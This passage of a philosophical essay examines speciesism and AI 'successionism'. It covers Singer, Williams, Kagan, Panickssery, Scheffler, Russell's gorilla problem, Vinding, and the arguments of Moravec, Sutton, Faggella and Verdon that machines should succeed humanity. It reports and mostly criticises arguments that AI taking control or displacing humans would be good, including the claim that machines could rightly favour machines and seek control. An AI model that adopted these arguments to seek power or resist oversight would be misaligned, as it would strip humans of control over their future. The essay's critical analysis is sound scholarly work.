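Singer replied to Williams in 2009, as did Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist at Oxford, in 2010. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes both and defends Williams against them. Asked which side he is on, Singer says he is on "the side that does what is right". He regards loyalty to one's species as a tribal instinct, like loyalty to one's country or race whether it is right or wrong. If a fair-minded and far-sighted judge found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, Singer thinks we should accept it, though he finds such a verdict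 far-fetched.

Singer's condition, as he words it, is demanding. It would have to be impossible to prevent the misery while leaving humans alive, and we would need good reason to trust the judge. A machine that stood to gain from our removal would be a poor choice of judge. Machines wouldn't meet the condition just by being happier or wiser than we are.

Singer and Savulescu also defend the impartial observer, whom many utilitarians imagine when testing for bias. This observer knows about all suffering and cares about it equally. Williams thinks that taking in every creature's pain would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in everyone's happiness too. Grau doubts that this would console someone in such torment. But a judge who awards damages can compare two injuries without feeling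 either, and an impartial observer could do the same. Singer and Savulescu seem to have the stronger argument.

Savulescu mainly objects that Williams's reasoning would excuse racism. A racist could treat "because he's white" as a reason by itself, just as Williams treats "it's a human being", even if racists usually invent further reasons. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might work in an imaginary world. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu, because a racist who stopped inventing further reasons would still be a racist.

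Williams has a better answer elsewhere in the essay. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because he ignores that they can speak for themselves. How we should treat them is the only question there could be about sheep. This distinguishes favouring humans over sheep from racism, but it wouldn't do much to justify favouring humans over machines that could argue their own case. Williams himself says that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

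Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary. Being human, he says, only means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and neither is morally important. He imagines finding out that half of the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't care, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter to us.

Grau replies that "human" in the ordinary sense isn't a genetic term. People had the idea long before anyone knew about chromosomes, and they would go on calling their silicon neighbours human. An imaginary case from the philosopher Travis Timmerman, described in Jaquet's *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025), supports Grau. Anomaly is a baby with human parents but such an unusual mutation that she could never have children with a human. She looks like any other baby, but she will never be cleverer than a dog. Jaquet expects almost everyone to call her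 human and say that the geneticists' definition was wrong.

This seems right, but it should worry anyone who hopes that being human will always separate us from machines. If silicon neighbours could be human in the sense that matters, then being human in that sense doesn't depend on what someone is made of.

Savulescu allows humans to resist being killed for the sake of a better world, but on grounds of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether an impartial moralist could justify resistance morally. On the moral question, Savulescu comes closer than most people to endorsing the ranking argument. He accepts that on one version of his view smarter people have more of a right to live, and he thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line.

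### Diamond and Setiya on being human

Savulescu thinks we can learn what people really value from what they do. Doctors disconnect feeding tubes from patients who will never regain consciousness, so he concludes that people value persons and not humans as such. Grau replies with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond's 1978 essay *Eating Meat and Eating People*. We don't eat our dead, but not because it would harm them. Eating someone who had died in an accident would be just as unthinkable, even if their relatives didn't object. Diamond thinks that seeing someone as a human being already includes seeing that they are not something to eat, so we don't infer this from their rationality.

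Customs can be wrong. Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, admits that his own approach has trouble justifying our treatment of the dead, but asks whether that is a reason to doubt the theory or the practice. Diamond's example shows that people value humans for more than their intelligence or consciousness. But respecting a dead body harms no other creature, so the example doesn't show that people are entitled to put humans first when doing so harms others.

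Kieran Setiya argues more directly in *Humanism* (2018) that we have reasons to care about human beings that don't apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. This applies equally to people born with severe cognitive disabilities, so his view avoids giving some of them a lower status, as Kagan's hierarchy does. But he has to hold that being human matters in itself, which Savulescu denies.

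Kagan isn't a speciesist, but in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) he argues that Singer dismissed speciesists too quickly. Singer can't prove that suffering matters; it just seems obvious to him on reflection. If it seems equally obvious to someone else that being human matters, Singer can't call that a prejudice just because they can't justify it further. This is a good reply to the charge that speciesists have no argument, but a sincere racist could use it too. To tell the two apart, we would have to ask which convictions survive when people know the facts and hear from those the convictions harm.

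Kagan also distinguishes two things a speciesist might believe: that everyone, whatever their species, should give human interests extra weight, or that everyone should give extra weight to the interests of their own species. The second is closer to Williams's view. If it means humans may favour humans because they are human, it also means machines may favour machines. Loyalty could then justify humans in refusing to give up control and machines in trying to take it.

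### Do people really favour humans as such?

Kagan doubts that many people are speciesists. He asks us to imagine Superman dying of kryptonite poisoning. Hardly anyone would think that Superman's pain matters less because he isn't human. Kagan concludes that people care about whether someone is, or could have been, a person.

Jaquet has two objections. The first is that someone who makes an exception for Superman could still be a speciesist, just as a white woman who looks down on black people but treats Asians and Latinos as her equals is still a racist. The second comes from an experiment that asked people whether they would save a human or an "Atlan", an alien with a mind like ours. Over half said they would save the human, and only a third said they would toss a coin. When the alternative was an equally intelligent ape from a newly discovered species, 85% chose the human.

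*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants. In one, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees with far greater mental abilities than scientists had assumed, then chose whether to help a chimpanzee or a mentally impaired human. Across the studies, most participants put humans first even when the animal was equally or more intelligent. They gave some weight to intelligence, but thought it mattered more for animals than for humans.

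Caviola and colleagues also asked whom a non-human should save. Many participants thought everyone should put their own species first, so an alien should save an alien. Others seemed to think even non-humans should save the human. Williams could defend the first view but not the second, because the second treats humans as more important from every point of view.

These results raise another problem for Williams. He thinks that racists invent further reasons for their preference, and that people who favour humans don't. But Jaquet observes that when people have to justify how they treat animals, they usually mention human intelligence, and he suspects that they make this up afterwards. To test the idea, he imagines glasses that show a bright aura around anyone who is rational and self-aware. If people only used species as a rough guide to intelligence, those wearing the glasses would start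 treating humans without an aura as badly as they treat animals. Nobody expects this. If Jaquet is right, people who favour humans discriminate first and find an excuse later, as Williams says racists do.

People differ in how strongly they favour humans. In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) developed a questionnaire to measure this, with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Scores were fairly stable over four weeks, and people who scored higher also tended to be more racist and sexist. The scores predicted how much people would give to animal charities and what they chose to eat. Caviola and colleagues also found that people valued some species less even after accounting for beliefs about how intelligent and sentient the animals were.

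Children favour humans over animals much less than adults do, according to two studies with 622 participants reported in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021). Children aged five to nine often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. Most children also chose to save ten pigs over one human. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs.

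Children might have chosen this way because they care less about intelligence, so Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (*Becoming Speciesist*, 2025) separated intelligence from species. They told 64 American adults and 58 American children a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally. The participants then saw pairs of sinking boats and chose which passenger to save, or said they couldn't decide. The researchers repeated the study in Spain with 91 adults and 94 children.

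In both countries, children were less inclined than adults to save the human. This was generally true however clever the two passengers were, though in the American sample the difference wasn't statistically significant when the choice was between a clever monkey and a less clever person. American adults also preferred the cleverer of two people and the cleverer of two monkeys, while American children showed no clear preference in either case.

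### Why a common preference can still be wrong

Most adults in these experiments favour humans, but that doesn't make it right. The same American adults tended to save a clever person over a less clever one, and few people would conclude from this that clever people have a greater right to live.

The origins of the preference for humans might also give us reason to doubt it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Wilks and colleagues suggest that strong speciesism may emerge only in adolescence, at least in Western cultures, as young people become more aware of how adults use animals. Jaquet has argued elsewhere that people who eat meat but don't like hurting animals feel discomfort, which they can relieve by deciding that animals don't matter much. If he is right, the preference is convenient for the people who have it, and we should trust it less. But because people don't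 eat Atlans, this wouldn't explain why they save humans first.

The children's answers don't settle the question either. Perhaps children judge correctly until adults teach them to value animals less, or perhaps they haven't yet understood what a person loses by dying. You can't tell which explanation is right without already knowing which choice was right. Caviola and colleagues think their own work can inform the ethical debate but not resolve it.

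These experiments also concern rescues. Someone who would save a human before an equally intelligent alien might not think that humans should govern the alien, or be willing to fight to avoid being governed by it.

### Humans as family

Many people who favour humans compare this to favouring their families. You can love your daughter more than the girl next door without thinking that she is a better child or that her life is worth more. In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery uses this comparison to argue against replacing humanity with AI. She concedes that a theory of value on which only biological humans matter would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to similar strangers, and she wouldn't kill or sterilise her family to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier.

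Panickssery could accept humans turning into something very different, as long as each generation came from the last and approved of the next, but she rejects replacement by something else. To illustrate replacement, she imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She also distinguishes between being glad that some kind of mind would survive if human extinction were inevitable and choosing extinction because the survivors would be better.

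Panickssery says that biology gave her her preference for humans. The experiments with children make this less certain, at least as an explanation of why adults favour humans over animals. A biological origin wouldn't justify the preference anyway, since we probably also inherited an urge to hurt people who oppose us, which we are right to resist. But her argument doesn't depend on where the preference came from. Most people think parents may love their own children best, whatever the evolutionary explanation.

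This defence is harder to extend to eight billion strangers. Someone in Norway has no relationship with most people in Peru, and may be much closer to her dog. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, Jaquet argues against defences of this kind on the grounds that a feature can only justify differences in treatment based on that feature. If close relationships are what matter, they justify favouring those we are close to, but not favouring every human over every non-human.

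Panickssery can avoid much of this problem. Nearly everyone has people they love, and a plan to replace humanity threatens all of them. The Norwegian can resist it for her son's sake and the Peruvian for his sister's, and they can help each other even if neither cares about species. Panickssery expects most people to share her preference and hopes to work with them on that basis. Such an alliance is a good reason not to give up power to machines that might remove us, though it would be a poor reason to mistreat a machine that threatened no one.

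### Unfinished work

A person with no family might still mind if humanity ended. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He also borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile, so humanity will end without anyone dying early.

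Scheffler thinks most people in either situation would lose interest in much of what they do. Starting a fifty-year search for a cancer treatment would have little point. Even writing a novel or studying history might seem less worthwhile, because people see these activities as part of something that will continue. He concludes that the existence of future people we will never meet matters to us more than we usually notice. In a later book, *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last.

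Scheffler's argument is partly a guess about psychology. Some people would presumably keep playing chess even if they knew an asteroid was going to end humanity. But if he is broadly right, people have a reason to want humanity to continue that doesn't depend on humans being superior. For example, someone who has spent her life on Welsh poetry wants people to keep reading it, whether or not it's the best poetry in the world.

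Species loyalty, family ties and attachment to human projects don't permit the same things.

| Ground for favouring humans | Resisting displacement | Giving humans extra weight | Ignoring outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the species | Yes, but machines could resist humans for the same reason. | Yes, if being human matters in itself, though Williams and Grau don't say how much. | No. Williams thinks humans should care about animals too. |
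| Relationships like those of a family | Yes. Nobody has to give up their family for a better one. | Yes for those we are close to, but much less clearly for strangers. | No. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not take food from a starving neighbour's child. |
| Attachment to what humans have made and left unfinished | Yes, if the work would end without us or lose its point. | Hardly. A drowning stranger who has never read a poem should get the same help as a poet. | No. It might even be a reason to welcome outsiders who want to join in. |

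In the example with 100 units of energy, any of these grounds might support keeping the ten humans alive, but none would justify letting them take all 100 units for their own comfort while 990 conscious machines went without. Most people think parents may spend money on their child's piano lessons even when it could have saved a stranger's life, but parents may not rob the stranger to pay for the lessons. Favouring humans is easier to defend when it means keeping what is already ours than when it means taking from others.

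That distinction helps the case for keeping control over our own lives, but not for having complete control over machines if they were conscious. Complete control would mean deciding whether they lived or died, and a family's love for its own members wouldn't justify that much power over everyone else.

### Could machines be family?

If people may favour their families, it matters who belongs to the family. Parents can love an adopted child as much as a biological one, so family doesn't require shared genes. Panickssery herself says she might accept descendants who lived in a simulation, if the first generation were faithful copies of real people and every generation had a full life. She doubts that anyone will build AI this way. Grau's silicon neighbours would also be family if they had grown up among us.

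The philosopher John Danaher uses Scheffler's argument to make a case for creating machines. In *Why We Should Create Artificial Offspring* (2018), he accepts that our lives mean more if others like us will live after we die, but argues that those others needn't be biological. We could construct them, with some human qualities and some non-human ones. His main example is robots with artificial intelligence. He thinks creating such beings may even be a better way than having children to make sure that someone carries on.

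Danaher's argument works best for projects that don't need humans. If a mathematician cares only that someone eventually proves her conjecture, a machine will do. But a doctor working on a cure for cancer wants people to be cured, and she would take no comfort in machines perfecting the treatment after the last patient died. Many projects fall in between. A machine could write Welsh poetry, but it might have to care about something to continue the tradition rather than only imitate it.

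This makes consciousness important again. Scheffler's readers want other people to enjoy and value things after they themselves are gone. Machines that felt nothing could keep the libraries open and the orchestras playing, but no one would be reading or listening. Anyone who took this for survival would be mistaken, and we may not be able to tell in advance whether the machines will feel anything.

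Even conscious machines might not be our offspring in the way that matters. Parents spend years caring for a child who depends on them, and the child usually comes to care for them in return. AI companies train their systems, sell access to them and withdraw them when better ones arrive. Treating a child this way would be monstrous, so if current systems were our children, we would have to stop treating them as products long before we considered handing them the future. Danaher could agree, since he recommends creating artificial offspring and doesn't claim that we already have.

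Sutton says that treating AI as our offspring is a choice, but it also isn't clear who gets to make it. If it is a choice, people who choose otherwise aren't making a mistake, and nothing in the idea of family obliges them to hand control to AI. Nobody can adopt a child on behalf of everyone else. If a few companies called their systems humanity's children, the rest of humanity could reasonably object that they hadn't been consulted.

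Danaher also argues only for creating artificial offspring, which humans could do while staying alive and in charge. Most parents want their children to have good lives and hope to be around to see them. They usually pass things on gradually, and they can refuse to if a child turns out cruel or reckless. King Lear gave his kingdom to his daughters while he was still alive, and two of them soon shut him out in a storm. He would have been wiser to keep the kingdom, even though they were his family.

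## What does the comparison with chimpanzees show?

Successionists often compare humans with chimpanzees, as do people who are afraid of AI. Those who are afraid predict that machines more capable than us would decide what happens to us, just as we now decide what happens to chimpanzees because we are more capable than they are. Successionists argue that it would be good for machines to dominate humans, because they think it was good that humans came to dominate the other apes.

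### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the forecast the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas and humans split about ten million years ago. Humans became much more intelligent, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans choose to do. According to You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, he asks why we would end up any better off than the gorillas if we built something much more intelligent than ourselves. Machines could put us in the gorillas' position without hating us, just by being good at pursuing an aim that left out our welfare. In AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he says that it "doesn't take a genius" to see the problem, and that Alan Turing was already lecturing about it in 1951.

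Russell wants to stop the forecast from coming true. In his book *Human Compatible*, which he discusses in Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he proposes that developers stop giving machines fixed goals and instead have the machines learn what people want by observing them. He can take the forecast seriously without accepting the justification, just as a general can predict that the larger army will win without thinking it deserves to.

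The justification needs two premises that the forecast doesn't:

1. It was good that humans came to dominate the other apes.
2. Machine dominance over humans would share whatever made human dominance good.

Either claim could be false even if machines are certain to overpower us. The first is in doubt if humans have done more harm than good. The second is false if human dominance was good because of things like friendship and music, and the machines have nothing comparable.

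### How the other apes have fared

Africa once had between one and two million chimpanzees. Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*, put the current number at fewer than 460,000 and cite a prediction that it will fall by more than half over the next 75 years. Chimpanzees have already disappeared from at least three countries. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes three of the four subspecies as Endangered and the fourth, the western chimpanzee, as Critically Endangered on its Red List of threatened species.

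Western chimpanzees declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*. More than a tenth of them live in areas where governments or companies plan large infrastructure projects, and national protected areas cover only 17% of their range. These numbers are estimates, because chimpanzees are hard to count in dense forest. A ten-year survey of western equatorial Africa found nearly 130,000 central chimpanzees, more than researchers had expected.

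The Red List assessment *Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016) attributes the decline of chimpanzees to poaching, infectious disease and the loss of habitat to expanding human activities. Poachers kill chimpanzees deliberately, but farmers and mining companies mostly just want the land. This fits Russell's warning that a more capable species can do great harm without malice.

Gorillas illustrate the forecast even better, because some of them are doing well. Deutschlandfunk's *Artenschutz* (2026) reports that there were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas in the 1980s and that intensive conservation has allowed their numbers to grow again. Eastern lowland gorillas have declined by about 60% over the past 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, because of poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict. Mountain gorillas recovered because people decided to protect them, not because they became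 cleverer or better behaved. The forecast is that humans would likewise depend on the choices of machines, and this could be true even if the machines chose well.

### Vinding on the step that cannot be repeated

Humans and the other apes are only one case, though. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, points out that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live among but don't control them, and are sometimes killed by them. This suggests that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. The post says there is probably a qualitative gap between humans and all other animals, and leaves open whether there will be another between humans and machines.

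In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that humans went from zero to one in two abilities that chimpanzees lack, and that such a step can't be repeated. The first is symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and build up sciences. Humans went from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets very accurately, and a machine could only make those predictions a little better. The second is cumulative technology. Many animals use tools, but Vinding thinks only humans keep improving on what their ancestors invented.

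He adds that neither part came mainly from better individual brains. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but had nobody to teach them. People became powerful over thousands of years by learning from each other, writing things down and using each invention to make the next.

If Vinding is right, we would understand a superintelligence better than chimpanzees understand us. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can understand a great deal about minds more capable than their own. Similarly, the writer Ramez Naam says we could already calculate limits on what a computer the size of the solar system could compute, and could use game theory to describe how its parts might compete.

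Vinding also uses chess to argue that humans are closer to the limits of ability than people think. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict who will win. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates for the best possible player are around 3600. By these figures, Carlsen at his peak was about 2,600 points above a beginner and about 700 below the best possible player.

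But a gap of 700 rating points means the weaker player can expect to score only about 1.5%. Carlsen understands the rules perfectly and could learn how a chess program works, but he would still lose almost every game. Being able to understand a more capable opponent doesn't stop it from winning. Vinding admits that chess is a narrow game, but the forecast is also about who would win.

Differences of degree have often decided which humans had control. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The Inca had language, roads and skilled metalworkers, so the gap between them and the Spanish was one of degree. The Spanish had steel weapons and horses, and smallpox and civil war had already weakened the empire.

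The strongest reply to Vinding is that machines don't need to repeat the step, because they can learn from what people have written and start from where humans are now. AI systems in 2026 can write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and work for hours without help, and AI companies use them to help build newer systems. They are already contributing to the cumulative process that Vinding thinks made humans powerful. They can also copy what they have learned in moments, while a human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines being awake for only one day a month, and probably being overwhelmed after a few such days by how much had changed. Another commenter replies that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, so speed is the only difference left. But a large enough difference in speed could be sufficient for machines.

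The first step may not have started from zero either. Wessling and colleagues report more than 40 ways of using tools that chimpanzees may learn from each other, including cracking nuts with stones. Vinding can answer that chimpanzees don't build on these techniques as humans do. But the more culture chimpanzees have, the more the human advantage looks like a very large difference of degree, and the harder it is to rule out another such difference.

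Vinding mainly doubts that a single AI system will suddenly outgrow everyone else, because humans didn't gain their power by having one exceptional brain. Even if he is right, people could still gradually lose control to many machines working together. He says his argument doesn't justify complacency about AI.

His argument is a bigger problem for successionists who use the ranking argument. If humans rank above chimpanzees because only humans can think abstractly, the ranking depends on passing a threshold. A faster or better-informed machine would have passed the same threshold, so it would not rank above humans on that basis.

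### Would a superintelligence be like Jane Goodall?

Some people accept the forecast and are still optimistic. In *Are We Their Chimps?* (LessWrong, October 2025), a writer who works on advanced AI argues that a superintelligence with enough knowledge would look after us. It would identify with humans because it would know that they came before it and would share memories with them through conversations. It would want to preserve itself, and therefore also the humans it identified with. The writer doesn't expect this to happen without effort from the system's designers.

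A commenter answered that "chimps don't have a lot of rights". The writer replied that Jane Goodall, the primatologist who began studying chimpanzees in Tanzania in 1960, had worked tirelessly on their behalf. The next reply was that high intelligence wasn't the reason for her work, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists.

The writer's best answer is that people have limited attention, so they have to choose what to care about. Someone who campaigns for chimpanzees has less time to help refugees, whereas a superintelligence could think about both and much else. But people clear forests because they want the land, not because they are too busy to think about chimpanzees. As a commenter pointed out, people care more about other things and would happily give up some of the chimpanzees' welfare to get them. A machine with unlimited attention would still have to decide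 what to use the land for.

The writer also makes the prediction hard to test by defining "sufficiently capable" relative to the task. Goodall could speak up for chimpanzees but could not secure their rights everywhere and forever, and a top mathematician can advance mathematics but not protect the environment. For a superintelligence, the task is to behave benevolently. So if a machine harmed people, the writer could always say that it hadn't been sufficiently capable of benevolence.

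Other commenters doubted that identifying with humans would make a machine kind, since people identify with humanity and still murder each other. A machine could also value people while knowing it was separate from them, so developers might do better to aim directly at making it care. One commenter thought today's language models would be to a superintelligence what chimpanzees are to humans. Humans would be more like its gods, the commenter thought, though humanity's gods haven't had much success in getting people to obey them.

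One person who cares about chimpanzees can't do much for them when millions of others want the land. Even Goodall couldn't protect the ones she studied. eTurboNews' *Tanzania’s Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall’s Era* puts the chimpanzee population of Gombe National Park at about 150 when she arrived and about 77 in 2024. Disease is their greatest threat, and settlements and farms have cut them off from other chimpanzees. Goodall's work still helps the species elsewhere. The Independent's *BWINDI FOREST* describes a census in which her institute and the Ugandan wildlife authority counted 426 chimpanzees in a forest where earlier figures had come mostly from gorilla surveys.

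If a single machine had control, it might not face that problem, because its own values would decide what happened. It could then save us on its own if it cared about us as Goodall cared about chimpanzees, or ruin us if it didn't. We would have to know in advance which kind of machine we were building, and we can't learn that from Goodall's example.

Her example also does not show that machines should be in control. The chimpanzees of Gombe live in a park of about 34 square kilometres, and people set its boundaries. Humans might live safely under a kind machine in a similar way, but many would object to having no say.

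### Should our ancestors have stopped us?

The justification depends on whether it was good that humans took over. Suppose a group of apes several million years ago could foresee that some of their descendants would become humans and others chimpanzees, and that the humans would take much of the chimpanzees' forest and kill a great many of them. If the apes could have prevented humans from evolving without hurting anyone, just by persuading a few of the young not to wander off, would they have been right to do it?

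The answer depends on whether we judge by the apes' interests, our own, or a standard that favors neither group, though most people would say no without much thought.

The early apes had little to lose, because they would be dead long before any human cut down a forest. Humans are as much their descendants as chimpanzees are, and there are now about eight billion of us, so an ape who wanted as many descendants as possible had good reason to welcome us. But an ape who wanted her descendants to go on living as she did, in the forest with others like her, had good reason to stop us. Later apes on the chimpanzees' branch had an even better reason, because they would have no human descendants to make up for what their families lost. So judged only by their own interests, many of the apes would have been right to prevent humans from evolving. People today have more at stake than the early apes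 did, because they or their children might be alive when machines take over.

From our standpoint, it's obviously good that the apes didn't stop us, but we can be glad that something happened without thinking it should have. Many people exist only because their grandparents met as refugees during the Second World War. They can be glad to be alive and still believe that someone should have prevented the war. If the apes had prevented us, no human would have existed to regret it. Machines that replaced us could be just as glad that we had failed to stop them, whatever they had done to us.

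An impartial judgment has to include everything that followed. Billions of people have lived, many of them happily, and they have discovered and made a great deal, but chimpanzees have suffered and farmed animals have suffered far more. The future matters too, because humans might end factory farming and make the world much better, or they might spread their worst habits further.

People who accept an impartial standard can therefore disagree. Singer would have to take the billions of chickens very seriously, while Kagan would discount their suffering, though not enough to ignore it. Korsgaard might not rank the two histories, since each would be better for its own inhabitants. By an impartial standard, the apes may well have been wrong to stop us, but it isn't obvious.

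Most people who confidently say no are probably judging human history by human values. They think of science, music and love, which humans care about. Suppose the apes' descendants had instead become Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters and covered Africa with prime-numbered heaps of pebbles. The pebble-sorters would be just as sure that nobody should have stopped them, because without the apes' mistake there would be no heaps of 103 pebbles, but most humans would think the apes should have stopped them.

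The confident answer could still be correct. If moral realists are right, love might really be good and heaps of pebbles might not be. But then the human takeover was good because humans could love, not because they were more capable. The same reason would support a machine takeover only if the machines also cared about things that were really good, however capable they were.

Successionists also know how humans turned out, which the apes normally wouldn't have known. If the apes had known only that some of their descendants would become extremely powerful, with values nobody could predict, they would have had good reason to hesitate, just as spending the rent on a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Our position is closer to that of apes who couldn't see the future.

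### Where the comparison breaks down

Evolution produced humans very differently from how people are producing AI. The differences don't all help the same side.

| Difference | Effect on the forecast | Effect on the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. | It makes little difference. The more capable branch still decides what happens to the other. | It helps critics. Chimpanzees didn't make way for their own children but lost out to a relative's. |
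| No ape chose to make us. | It gives people some hope, because they can decide not to build machines that would overpower them. | It helps critics. Nobody can blame the apes for us, but people who build machines that displace others are responsible for the result. |
| Humans design and train AI. | It gives people more hope, if developers can make machines care about humans or accept correction. | It helps successionists if machines come to care about what humans value. It helps critics if people can use the same skill to keep control. |
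| Humans inherited much of their emotional make-up from apes. | It gives people more reason to worry. Humans have treated chimpanzees badly despite sharing many of their feelings, and machines may not share ours. | It mostly helps critics, because machines would need to get their concern for others from somewhere else. |

Popular accounts often blur the first of these differences. Gorillas have been evolving for just as long as we have, in a different direction, but a commentator in the Taipei Times (2024) writes that they stayed at the same biological level as the ancestors they share with us. This mistake makes it easier to imagine a single line in which apes made way for humans, who should now make way for machines. The commentator does point out that humans came about by chance, while people are developing AI on purpose.

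Developing AI is more like breeding dogs than designing a bridge, though. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but nobody writes the resulting network line by line or fully understands how it works. Dog breeders have done very well at producing animals that like people, but they had thousands of years to do it, and they could always overpower a dog that turned out badly.

The emotional inheritance could also slightly support the successionists' case, because some of it is unpleasant. In a 1993 interview quoted in KIOS's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us about how societies fall* (2026), Goodall said she used to think chimpanzees were like people "but nicer", until she saw one group split in two and its members kill each other. She said they had a "nasty, brutal side to them just like we do". A machine without this inheritance might have no urge to drive out its neighbours,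 but it might also lack the affection that makes a chimpanzee comfort a friend and that led Goodall to care about chimpanzees.

Ilya Sutskever has suggested another way machines could acquire empathy. In a podcast that a commenter quoted under *Are We Their Chimps?*, he predicted that people would want AI that cared about all sentient life. He thinks humans feel for animals because the brain, for efficiency, uses the same circuits to understand others as to understand itself, and that the same could happen in a machine. He may be right, but it's possible to be very good at understanding how others feel without caring about them, as some torturers and con artists are.

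## Does evolutionary history give a reason to hand over control?

Many successionists argue from the whole history of evolution, and some from the history of the universe. They see a trend from lifeless matter to life and from life to intelligence, and conclude that people should welcome machines as the next step.

### Four versions of the argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought machines would inherit the world from us as children inherit from their parents. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes his 1988 forecast that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought the progeny might look nothing like us, and imagined a "bush robot" whose arms branch into ever smaller arms, a trillion in all. He also imagined a machine civilisation spreading out from the sun and turning lifeless matter into mind. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*,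 Jan Kulveit quotes Moravec as less alarmed than many people because he considered the machines "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec also believed that a person is a pattern of activity and would survive if that pattern continued in a machine.

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked the reinforcement learning pioneer about succession. Sutton gave an argument in four steps:

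1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that control will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He then asks Patel to forget about being human and take "the point of view of the universe". Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. People are now starting to design beings that will be able to understand and redesign themselves. Sutton thinks we should be proud of bringing about this great transition.

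Dan Faggella's argument for a "worthy successor" is mostly about consciousness. According to Vox, in his talk at the 2025 symposium he called consciousness a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry it much further, and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? In *Lee Spector*, Faggella describes his interview series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes him to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

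Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism and writes as Beff Jezos, argues from physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) builds on dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up more energy. Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe favours life, then intelligence, then competing companies and states, because each captures energy better than what came before. They want people to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process.

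All four combine a forecast with a moral claim, and most of them add that nobody can prevent what they forecast.

| | Where things are going | Why nobody can stop it | Why it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Minds will move out of bodies and into machines. | Evolution leads there, and if one group refuses to build the machines, another will build them. | The machines are our children, and may even be us in another form. |
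| Sutton | Designed beings will succeed beings that copy themselves. | Nobody is in a position to stop researchers, and intelligence brings power. | It is a great new stage of the universe, and a success for science. |
| Faggella | AI may carry consciousness much further than humans can. | He relies on this least, since he asks people to choose which successor to create. | Consciousness is precious, so more of it, in richer forms, is better. |
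| Verdon | Civilisation will capture more and more energy and will leave biology behind. | Physics makes such futures far more likely than others. | We should side with the universe. |

### Spencer, Huxley and Moore

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, made a similar argument about evolution and ethics. He thought that stars, animals and societies all develop from the simple to the complex, and in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he applied this to behaviour. A microscopic creature drifts about until it bumps into food or something swallows it, while more evolved animals act with more purpose, and so live longer and raise more young. Spencer thought people use the word "good" for the more evolved kind of conduct. He believed the most evolved conduct would let everyone live fully without getting in each other's way, so he wasn't praising cruelty.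 But like Verdon, he distrusted governments that interfered with evolution, and he opposed taxing people to relieve the poor.

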